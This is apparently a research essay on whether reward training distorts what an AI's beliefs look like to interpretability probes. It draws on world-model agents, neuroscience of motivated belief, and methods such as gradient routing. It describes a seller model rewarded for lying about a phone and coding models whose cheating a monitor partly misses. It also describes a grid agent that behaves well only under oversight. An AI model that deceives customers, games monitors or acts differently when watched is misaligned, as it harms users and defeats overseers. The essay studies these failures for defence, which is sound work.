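| Hafner and colleagues, DreamerV3 | Reward and value gradients stopped, or image gradients stopped, 14 tasks | Performance depends mostly on the image gradients |
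| Hafner and colleagues, Dreamer 4 | Whole transformer trained during reinforcement learning, or only the heads | Small benefit from training all of it |
| Hansen and Wang | World model trained further with or without reward prediction, 200 tasks | No significant difference in prediction |

Training the world model without reward gradients seems to hurt performance only slightly. The games in the DreamerV2 comparison split 22 to 15, but a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time, so they don't clearly favour either choice. Removing the image gradients hurt performance far more. Hafner and colleagues conclude from DreamerV3 that future agents could learn much of their world model from data without any rewards, and Dreamer 4 later did so.

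Hansen and Wang come closest to comparing the representations themselves. They gave a pretrained world model 30,000 further training steps, either with a reward predictor whose gradients reached the latent dynamics or without one. Rollouts scored 3.14 decibels (with reward) and 3.01 decibels (without) above a baseline that repeats the last frame. A measure of how much the predictions depend on the agent's actions was 1.62 with reward and 1.67 without. Both measures score predicted frames, and two models can predict frames equally well while encoding a particular fact differently. The reward was also only a prediction target, and no policy was trained to increase it.

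Hiding part of the model state from the reward predictor may harm learning more than stopping its gradient does. *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) describes a Dreamer-type agent for Lunar Lander whose reward predictor could use only the 16 numbers of the current code $z$, not the 256 numbers of the running summary $h$. In one of two runs, the agent learned slowly and never reached the best score of the same agent without this restriction, probably because part of the reward depended on history. Both runs used the same random seed, so this is weak evidence.

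#### Detail that doesn't matter and facts that do

The usual complaint about pure prediction is that it wastes capacity on details like moving clouds and patterned walls, because the model has to rebuild every image. The image loss also gives little weight to a small but decisive object, because it covers few pixels. For example, Hafner and colleagues report that Dreamer 4 predicts complex interactions well, but that the items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or change over time. These errors matter because what the agent is carrying is about as important as any fact in the game.

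Some researchers respond by using the task to determine what the world model learns. *MuDreamer* (2024) drops image reconstruction and shapes the model state through predictions of reward, value, continuation and the agent's actions. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) keeps a prediction loss but uses gradients to weight it towards what matters for the policy. The policy therefore influences which facts the model learns, although no reward gradient trains the model to treat a given claim as true or false.

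The second of these methods, *Policy-shaped prediction*, also trains its encoder against what is in effect a probe. It fits a small network to predict the agent's own last action from the encoded image. It then trains the encoder to make that network fail, using gradients that pass through the network. Here the purpose is to remove information about the action, but the small network's failure is only weak evidence that the encoder has lost it.

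Modeling details that are irrelevant to the task uses extra computing power, but this is mostly an advantage for an auditor, who may need one of those details. For example, the leak in the phone is visible in the data but is no use to a seller who never pays refunds. Training a model to predict what customers write next week favors representing the leak, whereas training a value-equivalent model does not. If the model is trained on images, its decoder can also turn an imagined rollout into video, as Hafner and colleagues do with Dreamer 4. A person can then watch what the agent expects to happen, though only for things that would appear on the screen.

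#### The missing comparison of probe readings

None of these studies fitted the same probes to an agent with a prediction-trained world model and to one with a reward-shaped world model. They compared game scores, errors in predicted rewards and the quality of predicted frames. The claim that training the world model separately keeps beliefs readable therefore rests on how gradients flow during training, and on indirect evidence that prediction-trained states contain enough information for the agent to act on.

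The experiment would be fairly easy to run in a simulator, which records the true state of the world at every step. Researchers could train a Dreamer-type agent with reward gradients, the same agent without them and a MuZero-type agent on identical data. They could then probe all three for a fact that doesn't affect the reward and for one that the agent would receive more reward by getting wrong. The first probe would show whether reward makes a model drop facts. The second would test for motivated belief, but it would be a fair test only if the reward gradient reached the world model in at least one version of the agent.

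## Whether the brain keeps beliefs apart from reward

Byrnes's main evidence that a reward can depend on an agent's beliefs without corrupting them is that people feel compassion for a distant friend. Dreamer 4 can't provide this evidence because it pursues pickaxes and diamonds, and its reward doesn't depend on anyone's welfare. The argument from compassion claims that an innate brain circuit uses learned beliefs to set reward, and that the reward then doesn't alter those beliefs. Either claim could be false even if the other is true.

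### How an innate circuit could read a learned belief

Byrnes set out a model of the brain in the series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* and extended it to social feelings in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. In this model, the "Learning Subsystem", which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, starts out nearly blank and learns during a person's life. The "Steering Subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains genetically specified circuits, including the drives that supply reward. The cortex learns a world model by predicting the next sensory input. A separate value function, centred on the striatum, learns from reward how good each thought or plan is.

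The genome can't specify which neurons will come to encode "my friend is ill", because the cortex's code develops through learning. Byrnes starts with the easier case of spiders. A brainstem circuit can detect a scuttling spider from crude visual cues, but people also tense up when told that a spider is behind them. Byrnes proposes that a "short-term predictor" links the thought to the reaction. It takes activity in the cortex as input, predicts what the Steering Subsystem is about to do, and adjusts when the prediction is wrong. Once it has learned that thoughts of spiders precede alarm, its output alone can trigger the alarm. The predictor works like a probe that the brain continually retrains, using innate reactions as the labels.

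According to *Social drives 1*, a later essay by Byrnes, the predictor has to help produce the reward itself. A value function could also generalise from a visible spider to a hidden one, but it would soon learn that no punishment follows when the spider is out of sight, and people would then feel better as soon as they closed their eyes.

For compassion, Byrnes proposes a predictor that learns which patterns in the cortex accompany a person's own pleasure or distress. When the person notices or thinks of somebody else, attention to their own body drops for a fraction of a second. The same predictor then picks up the feelings that the cortex associates with the other person. As a simplification, the resulting reward is

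$$r \propto a \, f \, p,$$

where $p$ is how pleased the other person seems (negative for distress), $f$ is positive for friends and negative for enemies, and $a$ is arousal, which tracks how much the encounter matters. A friend's distress is therefore unpleasant and an enemy's is satisfying. This predictor learns only from the person's own feelings, so nothing in the circuit directly corrects it when it misreads a friend.

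Byrnes is confident about the predictors but calls the particular social circuits "much more new and speculative". In a discussion under *Social drives 2*, Byrnes adds that scientists have not yet identified the neurons for friend and enemy, as far as Byrnes knows. A sympathetic essay in *Asterisk* magazine lists indirect evidence. A disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types is in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes's model requires many special-purpose circuits. Other researchers have found hypothalamic circuits for loneliness and mating in mice. In young songbirds, dopamine neurons respond to how closely a sung note matches the bird's memory of a tutor's song, so a reward signal depends on something the bird has learned.

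Matching a note is much simpler than judging another person's mental state. A commenter under *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* accepts that the brain might read its own three-dimensional model of a scene and reward moving an object from one place to another, but doubts that a similar system exists for caring about other people's mental states. The indirect evidence doesn't resolve this doubt, because none of it shows a circuit reading a belief about someone else's feelings.

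Compassion might also have a simpler explanation. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that evolution didn't have to add a special ability for it, because a learned model of one's own rewards will also respond to other people's situations. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn different feelings about similar things, such as tofu and feta. On this view, a borrowed feeling would fade unless real rewards maintained it. USC Dornsife describes an experiment in which participants came to care more about someone after researchers linked that person's happiness to rewards for the participants. The effect outlasted the rewards, which slightly favours Millidge, but it was subtle, and the experiment can't show what would happen over years. If Millidge is right, compassion is an ordinary value function responding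 to beliefs, and the brain is no longer a clear example of a reward that a reader helps to set.

### How desire bends belief anyway

*Valence & Beliefs*, part of Byrnes's series on valence (the brain's running score of how good the current thought seems), gives the example of an empty wallet. Its owner doesn't spend the day reopening it in the hope of finding it full, because seeing it empty corrects their world model through prediction error, whatever they want. Bereavement is a harder test because few beliefs are less welcome, but most people who lose somebody go on believing for the rest of their lives that the person is dead.

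But valence also helps determine where people look and which thoughts they continue. Suppose someone wants to believe that socialists are violent. They can search for news about violent socialists, read the top 50 stories and avoid thinking about how they chose them. Prediction learning then produces a sincere belief. Reward influences the belief by changing what the person later observes, even though each update follows the evidence.

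The same thing can happen without any new observations. A person working out how to open a coconut keeps the thought "and then the coconut will be open" in mind while searching for steps that lead there. Because Byrnes treats valence as roughly linear, the pleasant ending adds to the score of every step. If a half-formed idea scores 0.1 and the ending adds 1, the total is 1.1 and the search continues. An engineer looking for flaws in a new widget has to keep "and then the widget will fail" in mind. If that ending adds −1, the same half-formed idea scores −0.9, and the engineer is inclined to drop it. The engineer may therefore never form a belief about the flaw, even if their beliefs about everything they considered are accurate.

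Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviews considerable evidence that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, but only when they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. We would expect this limit if desire can influence how people search for evidence but can't directly determine what they conclude. Byrnes adds that the bias is weaker where mistakes are quickly punished. Few people deceive themselves about whether they packed an umbrella, whereas a false political belief rarely harms the person who holds it.

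Compassion is especially vulnerable to this, because a friend's suffering gives a person a reason to help and also a reason to stop noticing. *Social drives 1* lists several ways people can stop noticing: they can look away, attend to the sufferer's deformities instead of their face, come to see them as an enemy or as unimportant, or persuade themselves that the sufferer is fine. Only self-persuasion has to change the belief that the person is suffering. The other methods leave that belief available and interfere with $a$, $f$ or the signal that yields $p$. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever attend to a suffering friend, and suggests that they do so partly because they want to seem compassionate and partly because anxiety forces their attention there.

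The wish for approval has similar effects. *Social drives 2* describes powerful people who surround themselves with flunkies because admiration feels good, and people who drift towards new friends when their current friends disapprove of their interests. Both groups then hear a flattering sample of opinions about themselves. These examples are Byrnes's interpretations of everyday life, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it operates.

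*Valence & Beliefs* also describes a more direct path. Byrnes thinks the world model receives valence as a sense, much like hunger, and uses it to sort things into categories. Somebody who likes religion but dislikes Scientology may therefore deny that Scientology is a religion. *Bayesianism and wishful thinking are compatible* formalizes a related idea, showing that two groups with the same prior beliefs but opposing goals can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence by fully Bayesian calculation, because their goals give them feelings that count as further evidence. A stop-gradient would not block this path, because the reward reaches the world model as data.

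### Dopamine and the learning of facts

The two-store proposal is simplest if the brain's reward signal trains only values. Dopamine looked like such a signal, because some dopamine neurons fire in proportion to the gap between the reward an animal receives and the reward it expected. Neuroscientists have tested whether dopamine trains only values by using sensory preconditioning, a procedure that *Preconditioned cues have no value* explains. A rat first experiences two neutral cues, A and then B, without any reward. Later, B comes with food. If the rat then goes to the food cup when it hears A, it must have learned during the first stage that B follows A.

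Sharpe and colleagues (2017), in *Dopamine transients are sufficient and necessary for acquisition of model-based associations*, used a version in which rats would normally learn nothing about a new cue, because another cue already predicted what followed. The rats first learned that A predicts X. The researchers then presented A together with a new cue, C, again followed by X. When they briefly activated dopamine neurons as X began, the rats learned that C predicts X, even though there was no food at this stage. After X was later paired with food, the rats went to the food cup in response to C as well.

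*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* tests whether the stimulation simply made C attractive. In one experiment, a dopamine burst helped rats learn what a cue predicted without making the cue itself rewarding. Another experiment used overlearning, in which rats respond less to A after too many pairings of A and B, such as 48 instead of the usual 12. Stimulation during the pairings brought on this decline sooner, as expected if dopamine strengthened the association. If dopamine had added value to A, responding should have increased.

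A drug experiment provides further evidence. Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021), in *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, gave rats a drug that blocks one of two types of dopamine receptor before pairing two neutral stimuli. They then paired one stimulus with a mild shock and measured fear of the other. Blocking either type of receptor weakened learning of the link between the two neutral stimuli. A drug that acts on the whole body could also impair attention, so this result is less specific than those from the stimulation experiments.

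So the brain uses dopamine for more than learning values. This counts more against a simple anatomical division between the two stores than against a functional one, because the stimulated rats learned a fact without coming to value the cue. Dopamine may carry several kinds of prediction error, including errors about neutral events. The review *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (2017) adds that dopamine neurons respond to cues whose link to reward can only be inferred, as one would expect if the value system takes input from a world model.

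Reward also affects how the cortex represents sounds and sights. Bao, Chan and Merzenich (*Cortical remodelling induced by activity of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, 2001) repeatedly played rats a tone while stimulating a region rich in dopamine neurons. The area of auditory cortex that responded to the tone grew, and the representation of nearby frequencies shrank. Shuler and Bear (*Reward Timing in the Primary Visual Cortex*, 2006) found that when a visual stimulus reliably preceded a reward, many neurons in rats' primary visual cortex began to signal when the reward was due. Reward therefore influences which distinctions the cortex represents well, as it also does for a world model trained partly to predict value. Neither experiment showed that a rat came to believe something false because it was pleasant.

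### When reward sets the learning rate

If dopamine amplifies learning and unexpected rewards release dopamine, reward could bias beliefs without ever pushing them away from the evidence. Let $b$ be a person's estimate of how often a friend has a good day, and let each report from the friend be $x = 1$ for a good day or $x = 0$ for a bad one. The person updates by

$$\Delta b = \alpha\,(x - b).$$

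With a constant, small learning rate $\alpha$, $b$ settles around the true frequency $p$. Now suppose the rate is $\alpha_+$ after good news and $\alpha_-$ after bad news. The average change is zero when $p\,\alpha_+(1-b) = (1-p)\,\alpha_-\,b$, which gives

$$b = \frac{p\,\alpha_+}{p\,\alpha_+ + (1-p)\,\alpha_-}.$$

If half the days are good and the person learns twice as fast from good news, $b$ settles near two thirds. A stop-gradient wouldn't prevent this bias in an artificial system. A test that ran updates from reward alone would miss it, because $b$ doesn't change without a prediction error. To detect it, an auditor would have to present identical evidence with different rewards and compare the resulting beliefs.

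Researchers disagree about whether people learn this way. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, asked people to estimate their risk of 80 unpleasant events, showed them the average risk of each, and asked again. Participants revised their estimates more when the average risk was lower than they had estimated, and less when it was higher.

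*A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (Shah et al., 2016) argues that this pattern is a statistical artefact. Suppose a non-smoker thinks that the average risk of some disease is 10% and that their own is half of that, 5%. They learn that the average is 8% and sensibly lower their own estimate to half of that, 4%. A method that compares the 8% with their original 5% would class this as bad news and record a failure to learn from it. Shah and colleagues showed in simulations that rational learners can appear biased, and they found no optimistic updating in five experiments. Garrett and Sharot defended the effect in 2017 with further tests. The criticism still casts enough doubt on the original asymmetry that these studies don't yet show that reward sets people's learning rates.

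### Active inference as a rival account

The two-store picture also assumes that beliefs and desires are different kinds of state. Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, cite drug users who expect a drug to be unrewarding but still feel compelled to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder who feel strong urges to do things they believe will have no effect. These cases show that people can want to do something without expecting any benefit from it, but they don't show that wanting never alters what people expect.

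Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, originally explained behaviour without separate desires. In this theory, the brain holds predictions, and when sensory input doesn't match one, it can either revise the prediction or act to make it true. A hungry rat presses a lever because it predicts that it won't be hungry. In *Beyond desire?*, Andy Clark describes desires as webs of prior "beliefs". The view is attractive because it explains perception, movement and motivation with a single process.

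Yon and colleagues object that one state can't do both jobs at once. A prediction drives action only if the brain gives it more weight, or precision, than the evidence against it. Suppose a hand is 30 cm from a mug, and the brain predicts that the hand is already there. If the prediction has nine times the weight of the senses, the brain's estimate of how far the hand has moved is

$$\frac{9 \times 30 + 1 \times 0}{10} = 27\ \text{cm},$$

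which is strong enough to drive the arm but badly wrong about the hand. With the weights reversed, the estimate is an accurate 3 cm, but the prediction has little power to move anything. Yet people can correct a reach in mid-movement, so they seem to represent both where the hand is and where they want it. Applied to compassion, the older theory would make the wish for a friend's health a stubborn prediction that the friend is healthy. It would therefore lead one to expect more wishful belief than people show.

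Byrnes raises a related objection in *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*. The brain can correct a failed prediction because the senses show what it should have predicted, but it needs a different method to learn from a failed action because nothing shows which action would have worked. In December 2024 Byrnes added that wanting something and expecting it can each occur without the other, which seems "deeply incompatible" with the theory's foundations.

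*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*, from March 2023, accepts that brains almost always implement perception and the choice of actions separately. It argues that the two still form one coupled system, because people perceive in order to act and each action changes what they perceive next. On this view, goals are "just beliefs about the future."

Active inference already had a better answer to the point about wanting without expecting. Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum (2024), in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, distinguish the older, "optimistic" theory from a newer one, which they trace to models published in 2015, that gives preferences a place of their own. In the newer version, an agent scores a plan $\pi$ roughly by

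$$\text{expected information gain} + \mathbb{E}_{q(o \mid \pi)}[\log \tilde p(o)],$$

where $q(o \mid \pi)$ is what the agent expects to observe if it follows the plan and $\tilde p(o)$ is high for the observations it prefers. An agent can then believe that it is in one state and prefer another. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, a paper that Friston co-wrote, state that the theory "explicitly preserves" the distinction between belief and desire.

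Byrnes's objection therefore succeeds against the older theory, while the newer one mostly agrees with Byrnes about the distinction between beliefs and preferences. It calls preferences prior probabilities, but they enter its equations separately from the agent's beliefs about the present. Wilson and colleagues demonstrate this on a simulated maze, but a separation in the equations doesn't establish how brains learn. The argument about coupling still counts against a clean split because, in Byrnes's own account, desire distorts belief through attention and action.

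### What survives if the separation is partial

Engineers can check directly that a reward sends no gradient into a world model, so the case for a stop-gradient doesn't depend on the brain. The brain was offered as evidence that a capable agent can function with such a barrier while its rewards depend on its beliefs about others. It supports a modest version of that claim, since people keep painful beliefs for decades and desire seems to change beliefs mostly by influencing what people look at and think about. If the commenter or Millidge is right about compassion, even this version has to rely on simpler cases, such as fear of a hidden spider.

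The evidence is less encouraging about whether tools can read beliefs reliably. In most of the ways sympathy fails, the person could still say that somebody is suffering, but the thought isn't active or no longer triggers the usual response. A model that sells phones, if built like the brain, might likewise keep an accurate belief about the leak but rarely think about it while selling. A probe that reads the model only during sales conversations would then miss the belief, even though reward had never altered it.

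The brain also has advantages that an artificial system may lack. Innate reactions steadily supply its predictors with labels, whereas a deception probe has no innate signal for when the model is lying. Many human errors have quick consequences, whereas a reward for sales might not penalize an AI's errors as quickly. Byrnes doubts that anyone can practically build a highly capable AI whose desires have no effect on its beliefs, because an agent that directs its own thinking can direct it away from unwelcome conclusions. Byrnes expects a sufficiently smart AI to learn habits that correct for this, as some people do, but nobody has built such a system yet.

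Engineers could copy the brain's involuntary attention. An itch is hard to ignore however unpleasant it is, and a parent whose child is late home keeps imagining accidents without wanting to. Engineers could add a process that regularly makes the system consider unwelcome questions, such as whether this phone leaks, while a reader examines the result. Reward training would never update this process. The system could still reason badly about the answer, but it couldn't avoid the reader by never raising the question.

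## Confining reward updates to part of a language model

In a language model, the weights that encode a belief also help choose the next word. Engineers who want to stop reward training from changing beliefs therefore have to decide which weights it may update. The strictest option is to update only the output head, but they could also allow updates to the late layers or to weights reserved for particular training data. Looser restrictions let reward training change more of the model, but they usually give less protection to the probes that read its beliefs.

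### Why the position of the trainable weights matters

Suppose a probe reads layer $\ell$. On a text $x$, the activations there are

$$h_\ell(x) = F_\ell(x;\, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_\ell),$$

where $\theta_k$ stands for the weights of layer $k$. An adapter, which is a small set of new trainable weights added to a frozen model, can change these activations if it sits at or before layer $\ell$. Freezing the original weights doesn't help. In the two-weight phone example, $h = wx$ was the belief that the customer won't check the manual. With an adapter $a$ beside the frozen weight, $h = (w + a)x$, and the derivative with respect to $a$ is the same as it was for $w$. The penalty therefore weakens the belief by the same amount as before.

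An adapter placed after the probe, beside the action weight $u$, protects $h$ from reward updates, as the stop-gradient did in that example. On a fixed text, the probe gives the same reading as it would on an untouched copy of the model.

But a language model writes part of its own input, so training can change what the frozen layers process. Suppose the original seller wrote "yes, it's waterproof" and the probe flagged that sentence. After training, the seller writes "plenty of our customers take it to the beach". The probe may not flag the new sentence, which would lower its average reading even though the weights below it haven't changed. Written reasoning can also change the input. If the trained layers produce a note that the phone passed a water test, the frozen layers process that note as evidence.

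Training a late adapter can also give the model beliefs that the probe can't detect. In a transformer, layer $\ell$ receives information about earlier tokens only from the layers below it, so what the late layers compute can reach layer $\ell$ only through the tokens the model outputs. If reward trains the late layers to predict whether a customer will check the manual, a probe at layer $\ell$ can't read that prediction.

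### A frozen trunk with a trained head

The strictest design freezes every layer and trains only the output head, the final step that turns activations into word probabilities. (Some models use the same matrix for the output head and for the input vectors of words. Engineers have to give the head its own copy first, or training it will change the bottom of the network.)

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, come closest to measuring how much improvement is lost when reward updates are confined to part of a model. They froze a model and used rewards on mathematics problems to train a single vector, which they added to the output of one layer at every token. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer produced over half of the improvement that full training did.

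Most of that gain came from making the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap. A full output head would probably do better because, unlike a constant vector, it can respond to the content of the activations. But it can still only reweight words using what the frozen layers already compute.

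Moving the vector one layer earlier in the Qwen model gave a larger gain. With ordinary random sampling, no vector in a single layer matched a set of vectors in all layers. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that such a set can equal full fine-tuning.

### Adapters in the late layers

How much performance a late-only adapter loses depends on which layers reward training needs to change, and the evidence on this is mixed. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) froze one third of a vision-language model's layers at a time during reward training. Unrestricted training raised the score for text-only reasoning from 26 to 34. The score reached 36 with the early third frozen, 38 with the middle third frozen, and 34 with the late third frozen. Li and colleagues conclude that the gains depend on changing the late layers, but on this measure freezing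 those layers gave the same score as unrestricted training. The results do suggest that freezing the early third does little harm to performance. To protect a probe two thirds of the way up the model, engineers would have to freeze the early and middle thirds together, which the experiment didn't try.

Two other papers suggest that confining reward updates to the late layers would make training less effective. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compares two reward-trained versions of a 64-layer coding model by exchanging blocks of layers between them. Reward training had changed nearly all the layers by similar amounts, but the middle 32 accounted for all of the difference in behaviour, and the last 16 had almost no effect on it. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) reports that the 30% of layers with the largest reward gradients accounted for only 35.7% of the total, compared with more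 than 80% in supervised fine-tuning. Cutting the adapters' capacity in the layers with the smallest gradients lowered test accuracy, even though the reward during training stayed the same. But in both papers, training could change every layer, and a model that can only change its late layers may find another solution.

Confining the adapter to late layers would have prevented at least one large change to a middle layer. Du, Tang and colleagues found most feature drift near the output, but *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports the greatest reorganisation around layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B. There, a statistic for how clearly the activations distinguished the turns of a game fell from 5,285 to 316 during reward training. A probe for the turn at layer 12 would have had a much weaker signal, although the model still encoded the turn strongly in later layers.

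Confining training to late layers may also make a model worse at describing the preferences it has learned. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose products for 100 fictitious characters with hidden preferences, such as how much one of them minds a noisy washing machine. After 1,000 steps, the model's choices matched the intended preferences with a correlation of 0.82, but its descriptions of the preferences had a correlation of only 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the first correlation was 0.92 and the second was 0.83, although the model was never trained on the descriptions. Over the same period, the learned preferences moved five or six layers earlier.

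Atkinson and colleagues then trained adapters in only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers of a 40-layer model, and the model described itself markedly more accurately than when they trained later layers too. They trained it on examples of correct choices, not with rewards. If reward training behaves similarly, confining updates to the later layers, the safest option for the probe, would be the worst option for honest self-description.

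### Gradient routing

Engineers can also choose which weights to update according to the data. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a method for this that works in four steps:

1. The trainers label some of the data and assign each label to a region of the network.
2. The network processes each example in the usual way, with all regions contributing to the output.
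3. During the backward calculation, a mask $m$ blocks the gradient outside the assigned region. The program replaces an activation $a$ with $m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \text{sg}(a)$, where sg is a stop-gradient, so the gradient passes only where $m = 1$.
4. After training, the engineers can delete a region, which should remove what the network learned there.

In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues used reward to train an agent that moved around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The designers wanted it to reach only diamonds, but they could check which target it had reached in only some episodes. The agent could observe whether a square was under oversight. Its network had one module for each target. In checked episodes, Cloud and colleagues updated only the module for the target the agent had reached, and in the rest they updated the whole network. After training, they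 used only the diamond module to steer the agent. With 5% oversight, it did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much oversight. An agent trained with an ordinary penalty learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek nearby ones otherwise.

The method worked even though most episodes had no label. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to "absorption": once a region handles some behaviour, it also contributes to the network's output on related unlabelled examples. This reduces the errors on those examples, so the rest of the network is less likely to learn the behaviour too.

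#### Larger models

Masking activations still lets some updates reach weights outside the region. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead calculated every gradient normally and then set the gradients of the protected weights to zero. An engineer would need this version for a strict barrier. They also measured absorption and found that, in one model, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens gave the protected weights about as much Spanish ability as an ordinary model would gain from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% as many. This leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

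*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) builds separate modules for specialist subjects during pretraining. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies reward learning again, in models far larger than the grid agent.

| Source | Data that the researchers routed | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
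| Shilov and colleagues | Biology articles, in pretraining | 254 million parameters | About 5–6% of training compute |
| Roland and colleagues | Specialist subjects, in pretraining | 5 billion | General performance worth 94% of the baseline's compute, in a small test on stories |
| Ward and colleagues | Cheating that a monitor caught, after pretraining | 8 billion with reward, 32 billion with imitation | Often worse at the task than training with a penalty |

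Ward and colleagues froze a pretrained model and added two adapters to every layer. When a monitor flagged an answer as cheating, only one adapter, the "forget" adapter, learned from it. Unflagged answers updated both. The monitor never altered the reward. In their main test, the model had to solve arithmetic puzzles in code and could cheat in three ways, of which the monitor detected one. A reward penalty eliminated the detectable cheat, but the model then used another cheat in about 26% of its answers. With the two-adapter method, the model cheated in up to 38% of answers during training, but deleting the forget adapter brought all cheating close to zero. In a version of the test where cheating was impossible, the model without the forget adapter had a solve rate about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's.

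The results were worse in six toy environments. Ward and colleagues normally also train the model with the forget adapter switched off, so that the model still works after they delete the adapter. Without this extra training, performance on the intended task fell to near zero in two of the six.

This is good evidence that a detector can guide training without becoming a training target. The method separates one kind of behaviour from another, but it does not protect beliefs from reward updates. Both adapters change every layer, so reward could affect what a probe reads anywhere in the network.

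*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses a looser restriction, limiting the directions in which reward can move the weights instead of which weights it can change. The method takes a few supervised steps on clean data, finds the main directions in which the weights moved, and projects later reward gradients onto them. The paper reports that this substantially delays reward hacking. But the clean steps may have changed beliefs too, and reward could then keep moving the weights in the directions that changed them.

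### The proposal to update only desires

A commenter on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* suggested using gradient routing to build Byrnes's two stores inside a language model, so that rewards derived from a probe would update only "parameters responsible for desires and not beliefs". *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* compares four ways to train on a probe's readings and ranks a separation like Byrnes's as the least damaging to the probe, but says it would probably be "quite hard with LLMs".

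As worded, the proposal restricts only the rewards that come from the probe. Suppose a false claim brings the phone seller a reward of 1 for the sale and a penalty of 0.8 from the probe. If the total of 0.2 updates both weights in the earlier example, the belief that the customer won't check rises by $0.1 \times 0.2 \times 0.310 \approx 0.006$. If the penalty reaches only the action weight, the belief rises by 0.031, five times as much, because the penalty no longer cancels most of the sale's effect on the belief weight. To protect beliefs, engineers would also have to keep the sales reward from updating the belief weight.

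The commenter left two questions open. One is whether engineers must impose the structure during pretraining or can use interpretability tools afterwards to find where to mask. Ward and colleagues' adapters show that engineers can give new behaviour its own weights after pretraining. Desires the model already has are harder to isolate. Pretraining text is full of people who want things, so learning to predict it gives a model dispositions as well as facts, and a module added later won't contain those dispositions. Using interpretability tools to find them may not work well either. Cloud and colleagues point to evidence that models can quickly relearn a concept after researchers prune the weights that seemed to hold it, perhaps because the exact weights are hard to identify.

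Reward can still put pressure on the probe indirectly. If the desire parameters sit before the probed layer, reward can change the probe's reading without changing any belief weights. Engineers can avoid this by putting all the desire parameters after the probed layer, but the preferences that Atkinson and colleagues trained moved towards earlier layers. Even with that placement, reward can still select for text that the probe doesn't flag.

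Another weakness of routing updates by a monitor's verdict is that reward can still favour cheating that the monitor misses. In Ward and colleagues' method, an undetected cheat earns its full reward and updates the adapter that stays in the final model, while a detected cheat doesn't update that adapter. Ward and colleagues think this did little harm in the puzzles because the model was already earning the reward with detectable cheats and had little to gain from others. They add that the method can fail if what the forget adapter learns doesn't carry over to undetected cheats.

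### Whether desires have parameters of their own

The proposal also assumes that some parameters hold desires but not beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) find that inferred beliefs are useful for predicting what highly capable models do. That supports attributing beliefs to these models, but it doesn't show where a model stores them or that it stores its aims elsewhere. When a prompt gives a model an aim, that aim may exist only in the activations for that conversation.

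Researchers have localised specialist knowledge and particular kinds of cheating fairly well, but they had labels for these, such as whether an article is about virology. Beliefs and desires are harder to separate by labelling documents, because a single sales conversation about a phone draws on both the seller's knowledge of the phone and its aim of selling it.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for an existing division within the model instead of creating one. They trained a probe to predict whether a model would answer correctly, then selected the 1% of activation coordinates that the probe relied on most. Setting these to zero in one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model cut its accuracy on a mathematics test from 75.2% to 37.0%. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one test of factual recall and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

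Damaging these "value neurons" harmed reasoning and left recall mostly intact. Xu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, partly because the chosen coordinates may simply have unusually large activations. Treating these neurons as desires is also a problem, because an estimate of how likely the model is to succeed is a belief about itself, and a system can expect success without wanting it.

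The preferences in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment could similarly be desires or beliefs. An adapter that makes a model avoid noisy washing machines on a character's behalf might encode a desire, or it might encode the fact that the character dislikes noise. Models that described their preferences accurately also used more of the same adapter components for choosing and describing. The similarity between the patterns of components used for the two tasks averaged 0.34, compared with 0.08 in models that described their preferences inaccurately. If a model can describe its preferences because the same representation drives both its choices and its descriptions, the parameters behind that representation encode both a desire and a belief about that desire.

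Engineers can still divide a network by training signal without knowing what each part contains. If reward never updates the early layers, it doesn't rewrite the knowledge in their weights. But the late layers will learn whatever raises the reward, and that can include new beliefs. For example, the phone seller's late layers might learn that customers in a hurry don't read manuals. That belief would be stored in the part of the network that the engineers had set aside for desires.

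## Rewarding a model from its own internal readings

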